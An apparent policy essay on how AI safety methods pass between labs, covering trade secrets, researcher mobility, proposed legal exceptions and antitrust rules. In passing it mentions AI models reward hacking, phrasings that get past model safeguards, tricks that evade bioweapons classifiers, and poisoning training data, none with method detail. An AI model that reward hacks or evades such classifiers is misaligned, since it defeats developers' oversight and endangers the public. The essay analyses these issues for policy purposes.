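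No one quoted in the post blames the law. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was why labs don't publish, and trade secret law doesn't stop a lab from publishing its own work. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", presumably among people who know each other in the San Francisco area. If so, some ideas already spread despite the legal restraints, and removing those restraints would increase sharing less than one might expect. According to the post, this kind of talk probably doesn't reach labs in China.

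DeepMind is the best documented case of a lab deliberately tightening its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made its papers harder to publish. The report cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some generative AI papers faced the six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher on the transformer, the network design that Google published in 2017 and that today's language models depend on: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

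Some of the research DeepMind reportedly withheld bears directly on safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that showed Google's own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Nolan, DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

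All of this describes the labs in 2025 or earlier. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, reported in general terms that companies were keeping private research that they might once have shared. More recent evidence is about outside reviewers. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pressed until at least October 5, 2026 for strict control over what independent reviewers of their models could make public. Both had promised the month before to let reviewers work freely.

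The labs said they worried that reviewers working inside one lab might carry its trade secrets to another. Ideas under discussion included having lab staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone from reviewing two labs at once. Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts. The law would enforce these terms because they are contractual, but each lab chose which terms to ask for. Their choices evidently differed, since Reuters saw one contract that lets reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent.

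### Research programmes that moved with people

Lines of safety research have moved between labs with the people who led them. Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI. From 2020, his group published a series of papers in Distill, a free online journal, on "circuits", small sets of connected artificial neurons that perform a recognisable task in an image model. Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, Anthropic's interpretability team published a mathematical framework for finding circuits in transformers.

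Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month to work on the same problem. OpenAI had announced the team's agenda in July 2023. That December it published the team's best-known experiment, which tested whether a weak model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic could therefore read the central ideas months before it hired Leike.

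A more recent move in biology fit the same pattern. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed, according to Nolan. DeepMind had published the method and its code in 2021.

The law didn't stop these people from continuing their work at a competitor, and no publicly reported lawsuit followed Olah's move or Leike's. Beyond what it could have read, Anthropic gained people who knew which experiments to run next, which may be worth more to a young research programme than any single result. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it also gained unpublished results. Because so much of the work was already public, these cases are weak evidence about how secret methods spread. They do suggest that publication makes such moves easier, because a researcher who has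 published her work can explain her programme to a new employer without disclosing anything confidential.

### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Makers of self-driving cars rarely share their records of crashes and near-crashes, though these would clearly help competitors prevent deaths. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of such companies who worked with the data every day, and found two main barriers to sharing it.

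One barrier was that the data reveal how a company works, because the choice of which moments to record and how to label them shows a good deal about the company's models. The datasets are also so expensive to build that sharing them was a political matter even between teams in the same company. The other barrier was that the employees regarded knowing how to make the cars safe as a private competitive advantage, not as something owed to the public. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one who called the data "the new gold" and another who complained that cars all over the Bay Area were collecting the same data again and again.

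Neither barrier is a legal prohibition. American and European rules require companies to report some information about crashes, and the companies mostly report the minimum. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem is incentives and that better sharing tools alone wouldn't solve it.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these views are, and engineers who handle data may not know why their company's lawyers or executives refuse to release it. The industries also differ. A self-driving car company can't put its cars on the road until it has shown they are safe enough, so safety is close to being the product, whereas a lab can release a language model without any such proof. Commercial secrecy about safety is therefore likely to be weaker at AI labs in general, but just as strong for the reward hacking fix, because customers would pay for it. Lab A's internal test set is the closest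 equivalent to crash data, since it is expensive to build and reveals what its makers were worried about.

### Weighing the explanations

Commercial strategy explains well why a lab would keep the reward hacking fix secret. It also fits the attitudes of the self-driving car engineers and DeepMind's embargo, which the company reportedly introduced to keep competitors from benefiting. It is a much weaker explanation for why Lab A would keep the bioweapons classifier to itself, since a competitor that copied the classifier would take few of Lab A's customers.

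Fear of misuse is a better explanation for the classifier, because a detailed description would help people evade it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but explain why the computer security field came to distrust secrecy as the main defence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and secrecy keeps away people who might have fixed it. The usual compromise is to tell the developer privately, then tell the public once there has been time to fix the flaw. A lab may not have a fix for every trick that fools its classifier, so the delay could be long. Fear of misuse is a reason not to tell the public, but it doesn't explain a refusal to tell another lab's safety team in confidence.

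More methods probably go unpublished because of the effort of writing them up than for any other reason, though these aren't necessarily the most important methods. Abolishing the legal restraints would help spread them, because researchers can share what they know without writing a paper. A researcher who moves from Lab A to Lab B could mention over lunch that a certain penalty scheme made the model timid. Minor engineering knowledge like this never gets into papers and is what a new colleague can pass on most easily, but at present her NDA may forbid it.

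So if the restraints were removed, the gains would be uneven. The general idea and the published paper (items 1 and 5) would spread about as they do now. The exact settings and the failed variants would reach Lab B within days of her arrival, and so would the test set if she were free to copy it. Most AI workers who change jobs go to a few large employers, so universities and small labs would gain less unless she joined one of them. Lab A would then restrict what its remaining staff could see, which would undo some of the gain.

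On this evidence, the company's choice probably determines whether a safety method reaches the whole field, while the law mainly affects how soon another lab learns the details by hiring someone who knows them.

The law also affects a company's choice about whether to allow publication. Researchers want publications partly because other employers can see them, and those who can leave easily are in a good position to insist on publishing. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki tracks AI hiring, told Nolan that DeepMind lost staff at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, although higher pay and valuable shares elsewhere also drew people away. A London lab that can keep departing staff out of work for a year takes less of a risk by forbidding publication than a California lab, whose safety team may be working for a competitor the following week.

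## A legal exception for safety research

Lawmakers could speed up the spread of safety methods by creating a safety-research exception, a rule that would let people disclose or use these methods despite secrecy, contract or patent rights. Several scholars have proposed exceptions to trade secret law for AI. Most want the public or a regulator to find out what a company is doing, which wouldn't necessarily help another lab do the same.

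### Proposals so far

*Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes the broadest case for an exception. Copyright law has fair use and patent law has compulsory licences, but American trade secret law gives judges no list of public interests to consider. Kilic wants exceptions that would help outsiders check AI systems for bias and other problems, and argues that the public mainly needs to understand how a system reaches its decisions. Lab B's safety team would need the system's internal mechanics, which Kilic describes as "of more interest to competitors".

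Kilic surveys two ideas that would better suit transfer between labs. Under "trade secret fair use", a judge would consider the purpose of the use, what the defendant had added to the secret, the effect on the secret's owner, and whether a reasonable royalty would be appropriate. Under "thin" trade secrecy, a compelling public interest would override protection for secrets with little economic or creative value. Lab A's bioweapons classifier might be such a secret, but its reward hacking fix would not.

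Sprankling proposes immunity for anyone who confidentially tells a designated official about an AI-related trade secret, as long as they have good grounds for thinking it could seriously endanger the public. Unlike the existing federal immunity, this would not require a suspected violation of law. But the danger must come from the secret itself, and a fix for reward hacking endangers nobody, so a researcher couldn't use this immunity to share one, even with the government.

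State transparency laws come closest to mandatory publication of safety research. They make the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but let them redact trade secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) proposes removing this right for information the public needs to understand those risks and how the developer manages them. The state attorney general could contest redactions, much as the federal government can for hazardous chemicals.

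This proposal is also meant to enable public scrutiny, but it could spread some methods as a side effect. Hattingh imagines a new safety test that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic premise. At present the developer could redact the whole test. Under the proposed clause, the developer might have to describe the test publicly, and every other lab could then use it.

In a 2024 open letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked for exceptions in their contracts that would let them warn about risks. They did not ask for freedom to share methods. Gurumurthy, Sen and Rielli, in *Private Algorithms And Public Interest*, come slightly closer to supporting the transfer of methods, because they argue that secrecy over data stifles innovation as well as transparency. None of these proposals is mainly meant to move safety methods from one lab to another.

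### The argument for transfer

An argument for an exception with that aim needs four premises:

1. Some secret methods would reduce serious harm if other labs used them.
2. The law deters people from passing these methods on.
3. An exception would do more good by spreading methods than harm by discouraging research.
4. A statute can define safety methods clearly enough for people to rely on it.

The first premise is very likely true, though nobody outside the labs can say how many methods it covers. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will look for the model that refuses least, so Lab A's classifier does limited good while Lab B's model has none. But Lab B may have no classifier because it doesn't want to pay for one or annoy its customers. If so, it has no use for Lab A's knowledge, and a legal requirement would work better than an exception. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of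 the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) recommends that regulators consider numerical performance standards, which don't force companies to disclose anything. Requiring every model to block a certain share of dangerous requests would also give Lab B a reason to buy Lab A's classifier.

The second premise has reasonable support. Law360 reported that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits. These suits can fail, as xAI's did against OpenAI, but a researcher may still keep quiet to avoid being sued. An exception would remove only her legal reasons for silence. She may also keep quiet because she owns shares in Lab A, or because she worries that future employers won't trust someone who talked about her last job.

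### The cost in lost research

The third premise depends on why labs develop safety methods. A lab benefits from using a method, and may benefit further because its competitors can't use it. The numbers in this illustration are invented and are based on the assumption that an exception would eliminate the second benefit.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing it | 10 | 10 |
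| Value in the lab's own use | 8 | 12 |
| Extra value of exclusivity | 5 | 5 |
| Total value with secrecy | 13 | 17 |
| Total value with an exception | 8 | 12 |
| Result of the exception | The lab never develops it | The lab develops it and others can use it |

Under the exception, no lab uses method X and every lab uses method Y, whereas without it one lab would use each. Suppose that either method prevents 4 units of harm to the public when one lab uses it and 12 when every lab does. The exception then allows 4 more units of harm for each method like X and prevents 8 more for each method like Y. On these numbers, it reduces harm overall if methods like X are less than twice as common as methods like Y.

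An actual exception would probably leave some exclusivity, because some researchers will stay and some who leave won't share. If Lab A kept half the exclusivity value of method X, the method would be worth 10.5, and Lab A would still develop it.

Lab A gains little from being the only lab with the bioweapons classifier. It presumably builds the classifier to satisfy regulators, protect its reputation or prevent a disaster, and would still have those reasons under an exception. Exclusive use of the reward hacking fix is worth a lot to Lab A, but the fix also improves its own product, so Lab A might well develop it anyway. An exception is most likely to deter labs from developing expensive methods that only just pay for themselves, such as a large test set that takes a year to build.

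Png found that research spending rose slightly under stronger trade secret law, which suggests that fairly few projects depend on such protection. But an exception could also make labs share less with their own safety teams, a drawback the illustration leaves out. The third premise is plausible for a narrow exception but much less certain for a broad one.

### Defining a safety method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a hard case for the fourth premise. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

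Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, partly to address the classic safety problem of giving AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. RLHF then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. If one lab had kept the technique secret, a judge would have had trouble deciding whether a safety exception covered it.

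A definition based on purpose would include RLHF if its developers were trying to make models safer, but labs could avoid the exception by describing the same work as product research. A definition based on effect would be far too broad, because almost any technique that makes a model follow instructions better also prevents some harm. The post-training techniques that xAI accused OpenAI of acquiring might qualify, and any engineer who took a training recipe to a competitor could claim to be sharing a safety method. Excluding every dual-use method would be clearer, but would leave out RLHF and the reward hacking fix.

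Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, warn that exempting matters of public interest from trade secret law is likely to lead to "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They are discussing exceptions for transparency, but uncertainty and over-inclusion are at least as serious for an exception that covers sharing safety methods between labs. Uncertainty would also make such an exception ineffective, because a researcher who can't tell whether it protects her will probably say nothing. Sprankling similarly complains that only a judge can decide whether the existing common-law privilege for disclosures about health and safety applies, and only after the disclosure.

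Keller and Aplin would instead give third parties a role in AI transparency and create new forms of "public-interest stewardship". Something similar could work for sharing safety methods between labs if an independent body decided in advance which methods qualified. The body could keep a short public list of methods, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction. The list would need frequent updates, but a researcher could check it before discussing a method. The fourth premise therefore holds for a narrow list of methods but not for safety methods in general. The bioweapons classifier would be on such a list, while the reward hacking fix probably would not.

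### Takings law and AB 2013

In the US, an exception also has to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under this clause.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its pesticides to register them for sale. The EPA wanted to use such data when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The statute had promised secrecy from 1972 to 1978, so Monsanto could claim a taking of data it submitted in those years, but not of data it submitted later. The Court let the statute stand because Monsanto could seek compensation.

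Musser describes two tests for whether a regulation takes property. A regulation does so if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise, judges consider the economic loss, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had a reasonable, "investment-backed" expectation that the government wouldn't interfere. Only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, which had no procedure for compensating the companies, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test the law failed.

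A statute that forced Lab A to publish its data mix and settings could be challenged on the same grounds, because publication would end the secret. Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising secrecy and send disputes over compensation to arbitration first. Lawmakers could also rely on the government's wider powers in emergencies and over public health. Hattingh adds that early laws matter because they shape what companies can reasonably expect. If states keep letting labs redact all their trade secrets, the labs will have a stronger claim against a stricter law later.

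xAI is testing the limits of compelled disclosure in its challenge to AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law makes developers of publicly available generative AI publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. There is no exemption for trade secrets, and the law reaches back to models released since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

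In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI hadn't said what was distinctive about its own. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

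The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily, and developers must comply with it in the meantime.

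xAI's free speech claim may be more dangerous to transparency laws than its takings claim. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that the appeal could undo other AI disclosure laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief on the other side, which argues for a relaxed First Amendment test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

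AB 2013 requires much less disclosure than a competitor's safety team would want. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Lab A could likewise report that it had added synthetic examples without giving their proportions. A victory for California would therefore not settle whether a state could require labs to disclose those proportions.

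### Immunity for a willing employee

An immunity would only stop Lab A from suing a researcher who chose to share a method. It would not require anyone to disclose anything, so xAI's compelled speech argument would not apply to it.

Lab A could still claim a taking, because the statute would let a former employee give the lab's property to a competitor. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where California had given union organisers a right to enter farms, even though the government took nothing for itself. The government could reply that trade secret rights have always had limits, including the rule that workers keep their general skill and knowledge. This reply would be strongest for methods that Lab A develops after the immunity becomes law, since *Monsanto* suggests that a company can't reasonably expect secrecy that the law no longer guarantees.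 For existing secrets, Congress would be safer offering compensation.

The immunity would have to come from Congress, because a California statute can't stop Lab A from suing under federal law. The EU could act more easily. Margoni and King (2026) note that the Trade Secrets Directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU law requires or allows it, so a new EU law on AI safety could create an exception without amending the Directive.

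### The risk of leaks to hostile states

A hostile government would want the reward hacking fix for the same commercial and military reasons as anyone else, and an exception that allowed disclosure to any AI lab would allow disclosure to labs that government controls. Someone who stole files for a foreign company could also claim to have been sharing a safety method, and prosecutors might have to disprove it. Publication could also help attackers. Musser notes that even general information about how a lab collects data can help them plant material online that will make the lab's models misbehave.

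An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. A safety-research exception could make a similar distinction by covering only approved recipients that promise confidentiality and have good security. But every additional recipient is another target for spies, and small university groups, which might gain the most from the methods, would struggle to meet a strict security standard.

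Some leaks could make people safer. If a foreign lab copied the bioweapons classifier and used it, the lab's model would be less dangerous to everyone, as long as the copy didn't also show people how to get around the classifier. Secrecy at Lab A also can't keep all reward hacking fixes from Chinese companies, since Xiaomi has developed and published its own.

### Three designs

Congress could grant immunity to researchers who disclose a listed safety method to an approved recipient in order to reduce serious harm. The immunity would have to override NDAs as well as trade secret law, and also protect Lab B, which could otherwise be liable for using what the researcher had lawfully told it. The researcher could then explain the method, answer questions and warn her new colleagues about failed variants. Congress would probably exclude copied files, to avoid encouraging people to download everything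 before they resign. Lab A would receive no payment, and the researcher would bear the risk that a judge read the list more narrowly than she did.

Lab A could achieve something similar with a contract clause allowing former staff to share certain methods. Disclosure is misappropriation only without the owner's consent, so one clause could remove both the contract claim and the trade secret claim. Lab A could keep the methods secret from everyone else by requiring recipients to promise confidentiality. The clause raises no takings problem and needs no statutory definition, because Lab A would write the list of methods. Lab A would probably include the bioweapons classifier and leave out the reward hacking fix. It might also refuse to go first, since competitors would gain its methods without owing it anything in return. Labs could adopt the same clause together if antitrust law allowed it.

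Under compulsory licensing, Lab B would apply to a public body, which would decide whether the method qualified and, if so, order Lab A to provide it at a set price. American pesticide law similarly lets a later applicant that offers to pay rely on safety data another company submitted, and an arbitrator can settle the amount. Payment would answer the takings objection and preserve some of the incentive to do research. In the invented example, any licence income above 2 would make method X worth developing again.

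Licensing has practical drawbacks. Lab B can't apply for a method it has never heard of, and Hattingh observes that the fact that a developer has achieved something can itself be a trade secret, so the researcher would need immunity just to tell the public body that the method exists. The body would also have to value something that nobody sells. If the case was slow, Lab B could release several models before it ended.

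The three designs would give Lab B different parts of the reward hacking work, assuming that the statutes covered it:

| Item | Statutory immunity | Contract clause | Compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General idea | She can explain it | Only if Lab A agrees | Available, but hardly worth the application |
| 2. Data mix and settings | What she remembers | Lab A would probably refuse | The full set from Lab A's files |
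| 3. Failed variants | What she remembers, with her advice | Lab A would probably refuse | Written results, without her advice |
| 4. Internal test set | No, if the law excludes copied files | Possible, if Lab A wants a common test | A complete copy |
| 5. Published paper | Already free to read, but any patent still applies | The clause could include a patent licence | The order could include a patent licence |

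If she joined a university instead, each design would also need a rule on publication. Lab A might let a university group use the test set in confidence, but not publish its tasks. An immunity or licence could allow the group to publish its conclusions while keeping the tasks and exact settings private.

A contract clause could be enough for the bioweapons classifier, because Lab A would lose little by sharing it with labs that keep the details confidential. Lab A is unlikely to share the reward hacking fix voluntarily, and an immunity would take away much of the fix's value without compensating Lab A. A compulsory licence would be fairer to Lab A, but by the time the public body had set a price, Lab B might have found a fix of its own.

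## Sharing between competing labs, and antitrust law

Existing law lets Lab A give Lab B its reward hacking fix. Lab A may license the secret, trade it for another or share it for free in confidence, and it may let its former researcher work on the fix openly at Lab B. The main legal worry about such deals is antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, which limits what competitors may agree with each other, even when each is free to do the same thing alone.

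### What a licence has to settle

Lab A first has to decide what Lab B may do with the method. Lab A could license the bioweapons classifier only for screening dangerous requests. A similar limit on the reward hacking fix would achieve little, because the fix becomes part of the model that Lab B sells. Lab A would more likely want a royalty, or a method of similar value in return.

The licence also has to specify who else may see the method. Lab B's contractors and outside evaluators might need it, but Lab A could lose its trade secret if the method is shared carelessly, so Lab A would normally insist on approving each recipient. The labs should also decide what happens if the method becomes public. The maker of Listerine agreed in the 1880s to pay royalties on the mouthwash's secret formula, with no end date. In 1959 a federal court in New York held that the company had to keep paying even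 though the formula had become public. A training method may be useful for only a year or two, so Lab B would want a much shorter commitment.

Some of Lab B's engineers will learn Lab A's settings and later join a third lab. Lab A has no contract with them, so it would want Lab B to bind them to secrecy, record who has seen the settings and remind those people of their duties when they leave. If the two labs also promised not to hire each other's safety staff, they could break antitrust law. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over promises not to approach each other's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the employees.

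Lab B will also adapt the fix to its own models, and the licence should specify who owns the improvements. If Lab A owns them all, Lab B has less reason to make any. If Lab B keeps them, Lab A may fall behind a competitor using Lab A's own method. A common compromise lets Lab B own its improvements and Lab A use them. European competition rules are stricter about clauses that give improvements exclusively to the original owner.

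### What the labs share now

Frontier labs haven't announced any deals to license secret safety methods to each other. Their best-known channel for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A vulnerability might be a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

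The published terms cover these dangers much more fully than remedies, and Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works. Under such terms, Lab A might warn Lab B about a trick that defeats bioweapons classifiers but not explain how its own classifier stops it. The warning would still be useful, since Lab B would know what to test.

OpenAI and Anthropic worked together more directly in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Anthropic reported, for example, that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Each company learned about weaknesses in its own models, but the exercise didn't require either to explain how it trained them. Felstead thinks testing only public models limited the exercise's value, because testing before release could catch problems sooner.

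Cross-testing can also expose the tests, because the owner of a hosted model can record every question a tester sends. If Lab A ran its internal test set on Lab B's model, it would want Lab B to promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was working with other leading AI companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. Their model is now FINRA, the body through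 which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors.

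As of late September, SAFA's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The reported plans don't require members to exchange training methods. SAFA might give every lab a common test for reward hacking, but Lab B would still have to find its own way to pass.

### Why antitrust lawyers worry

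Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, comparing the benefits to competition with the harm. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

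A good purpose does not justify an agreement that suppresses competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification. Lab A and Lab B would therefore need to show that their agreement helps competition, or at least does it little harm, and not just that it makes models safer.

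Felstead concludes that joint testing, incident reports and joint development of models for safety research probably raise no serious antitrust problem, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. The same reasoning applies to a licence for the reward hacking fix, because the fix lets Lab B offer customers a better product, a benefit antitrust law recognises. The antitrust risk comes from other information the labs might share in the process. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans could help them collude, and access to an unreleased model could let one lab infer the other's plans.

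| Agreement between Lab A and Lab B | Probable treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Lab A licenses its classifier or its reward hacking fix | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Each lab runs its tests on the other's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| They tell each other future prices and release dates | Risky, because it can help them collude |
| They promise not to hire each other's safety staff | Illegal *per se*, unless a genuine joint project reasonably needs it |
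| They agree to delay new models until they have better safeguards | At serious risk of being illegal *per se* |

An agreement to delay is the hardest case because it restricts output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. A lab can lawfully pause on its own, and all labs can lawfully pause if legislation requires it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would let a federal body require developers to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Labs that obeyed such an order would not need an antitrust exemption.

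The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for some research partnerships. It requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks the act could cover joint design of safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks.

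The act also protects standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in those bodies. SAFA might therefore qualify for protection that its founders would not share. It might not qualify if it kept competitors out of its decisions.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered partners with no more than 20 percent of a market between them. Another covered research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the frontier labs much.

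EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that promote technical progress and benefit consumers. The EU's standing exemption for joint research generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and the leading labs might exceed that. If they did, they would have to show that their particular agreement qualifies for an exemption. An American exemption would not protect them from European or British regulators.

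### The bill before Congress

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* as S. 5105, with a House version, H.R. 9914. It would create an antitrust exemption, a rule that certain cooperation between competitors does not break competition law. To qualify, the cooperation must address the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

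- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially weaken people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
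- improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The bill would let companies exchange "information or assistance" about a covered risk, and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk. Before agreeing to a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice, which the government would keep from the public. The part on exchanges would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or sharing information about prices or costs.

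The bioweapons classifier would meet the conditions much more easily than the reward hacking fix. Companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, so only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve any other purpose. A classifier that blocks help with weapons fits that purpose well. The reward hacking fix might count as a way of keeping models under human control, but it also makes a coding tool more useful, and Lab B would have trouble calling that benefit insubstantial.

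The receiving lab must also use what it learns for the permitted purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" on other uses. Lab B could keep the classifier's rules from its product teams, but it would find it very hard to keep from them a training method that shapes the whole model.

If someone sued, the labs would have to prove that they had met the standards of good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they proved this, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. So a cautious lawyer might still want to review each exchange. For the reward hacking fix, Lab A might do better to rely on the ordinary rule of reason, under which a better product counts in its favour.

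Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, so it could lapse in January along with the whistleblower bill. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But the Senate never brought the defence bill to the floor.

### How it differs from the 2015 cybersecurity act

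The sponsors modelled their exemption on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies tell each other about attacks and ways of stopping them. The 2015 act explicitly covers remedies, because its term "defensive measure" includes a technique for preventing or reducing a threat. As well as limiting antitrust law, the act authorises companies to share this information "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and requires courts to dismiss suits over sharing that follows its rules.

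The AI bill contains neither of those protections. It provides only that the cooperation does not violate "the antitrust laws", so a company could still be sued for breach of contract or trade secret misappropriation.

Even the 2015 act would not remove legal protection from Lab A's secrets. It expressly leaves existing contracts in place and does not abolish trade secret or intellectual property rights. Information that a company gives the government under the act keeps any trade secret protection it had. Congress evidently wanted to reassure companies that chose to share their information, without letting others share it for them.

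The 2015 act does not allow competitors to exchange customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The AI bill's list of forbidden exchanges omits both, so the bill is more permissive in this respect. Omitting competitive planning is hard to avoid in a bill about coordinated delays, since a lab can't agree to postpone a model without discussing its plans.

The 2015 act expired at the start of October 2025. Congress revived it the next month and later extended it to September 30, 2026. A company that wants to rely on the act now has to check that Congress has renewed it again.

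### Whether labs need an exemption

Supporters have some direct testimony that antitrust law inhibits cooperation. The testimony concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. American labs say Chinese companies do this to their models on a large scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, Meserole said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

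Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains how such caution affects researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably exists in other labs' models needs to contact those labs quickly, but a company lawyer may need time to study the facts before approving the conversation. Official advice on a proposed project can take months. The 1993 research act's protection depends on a contract, so it offers little help with an urgent call. A small start-up may not be able to afford the legal review.

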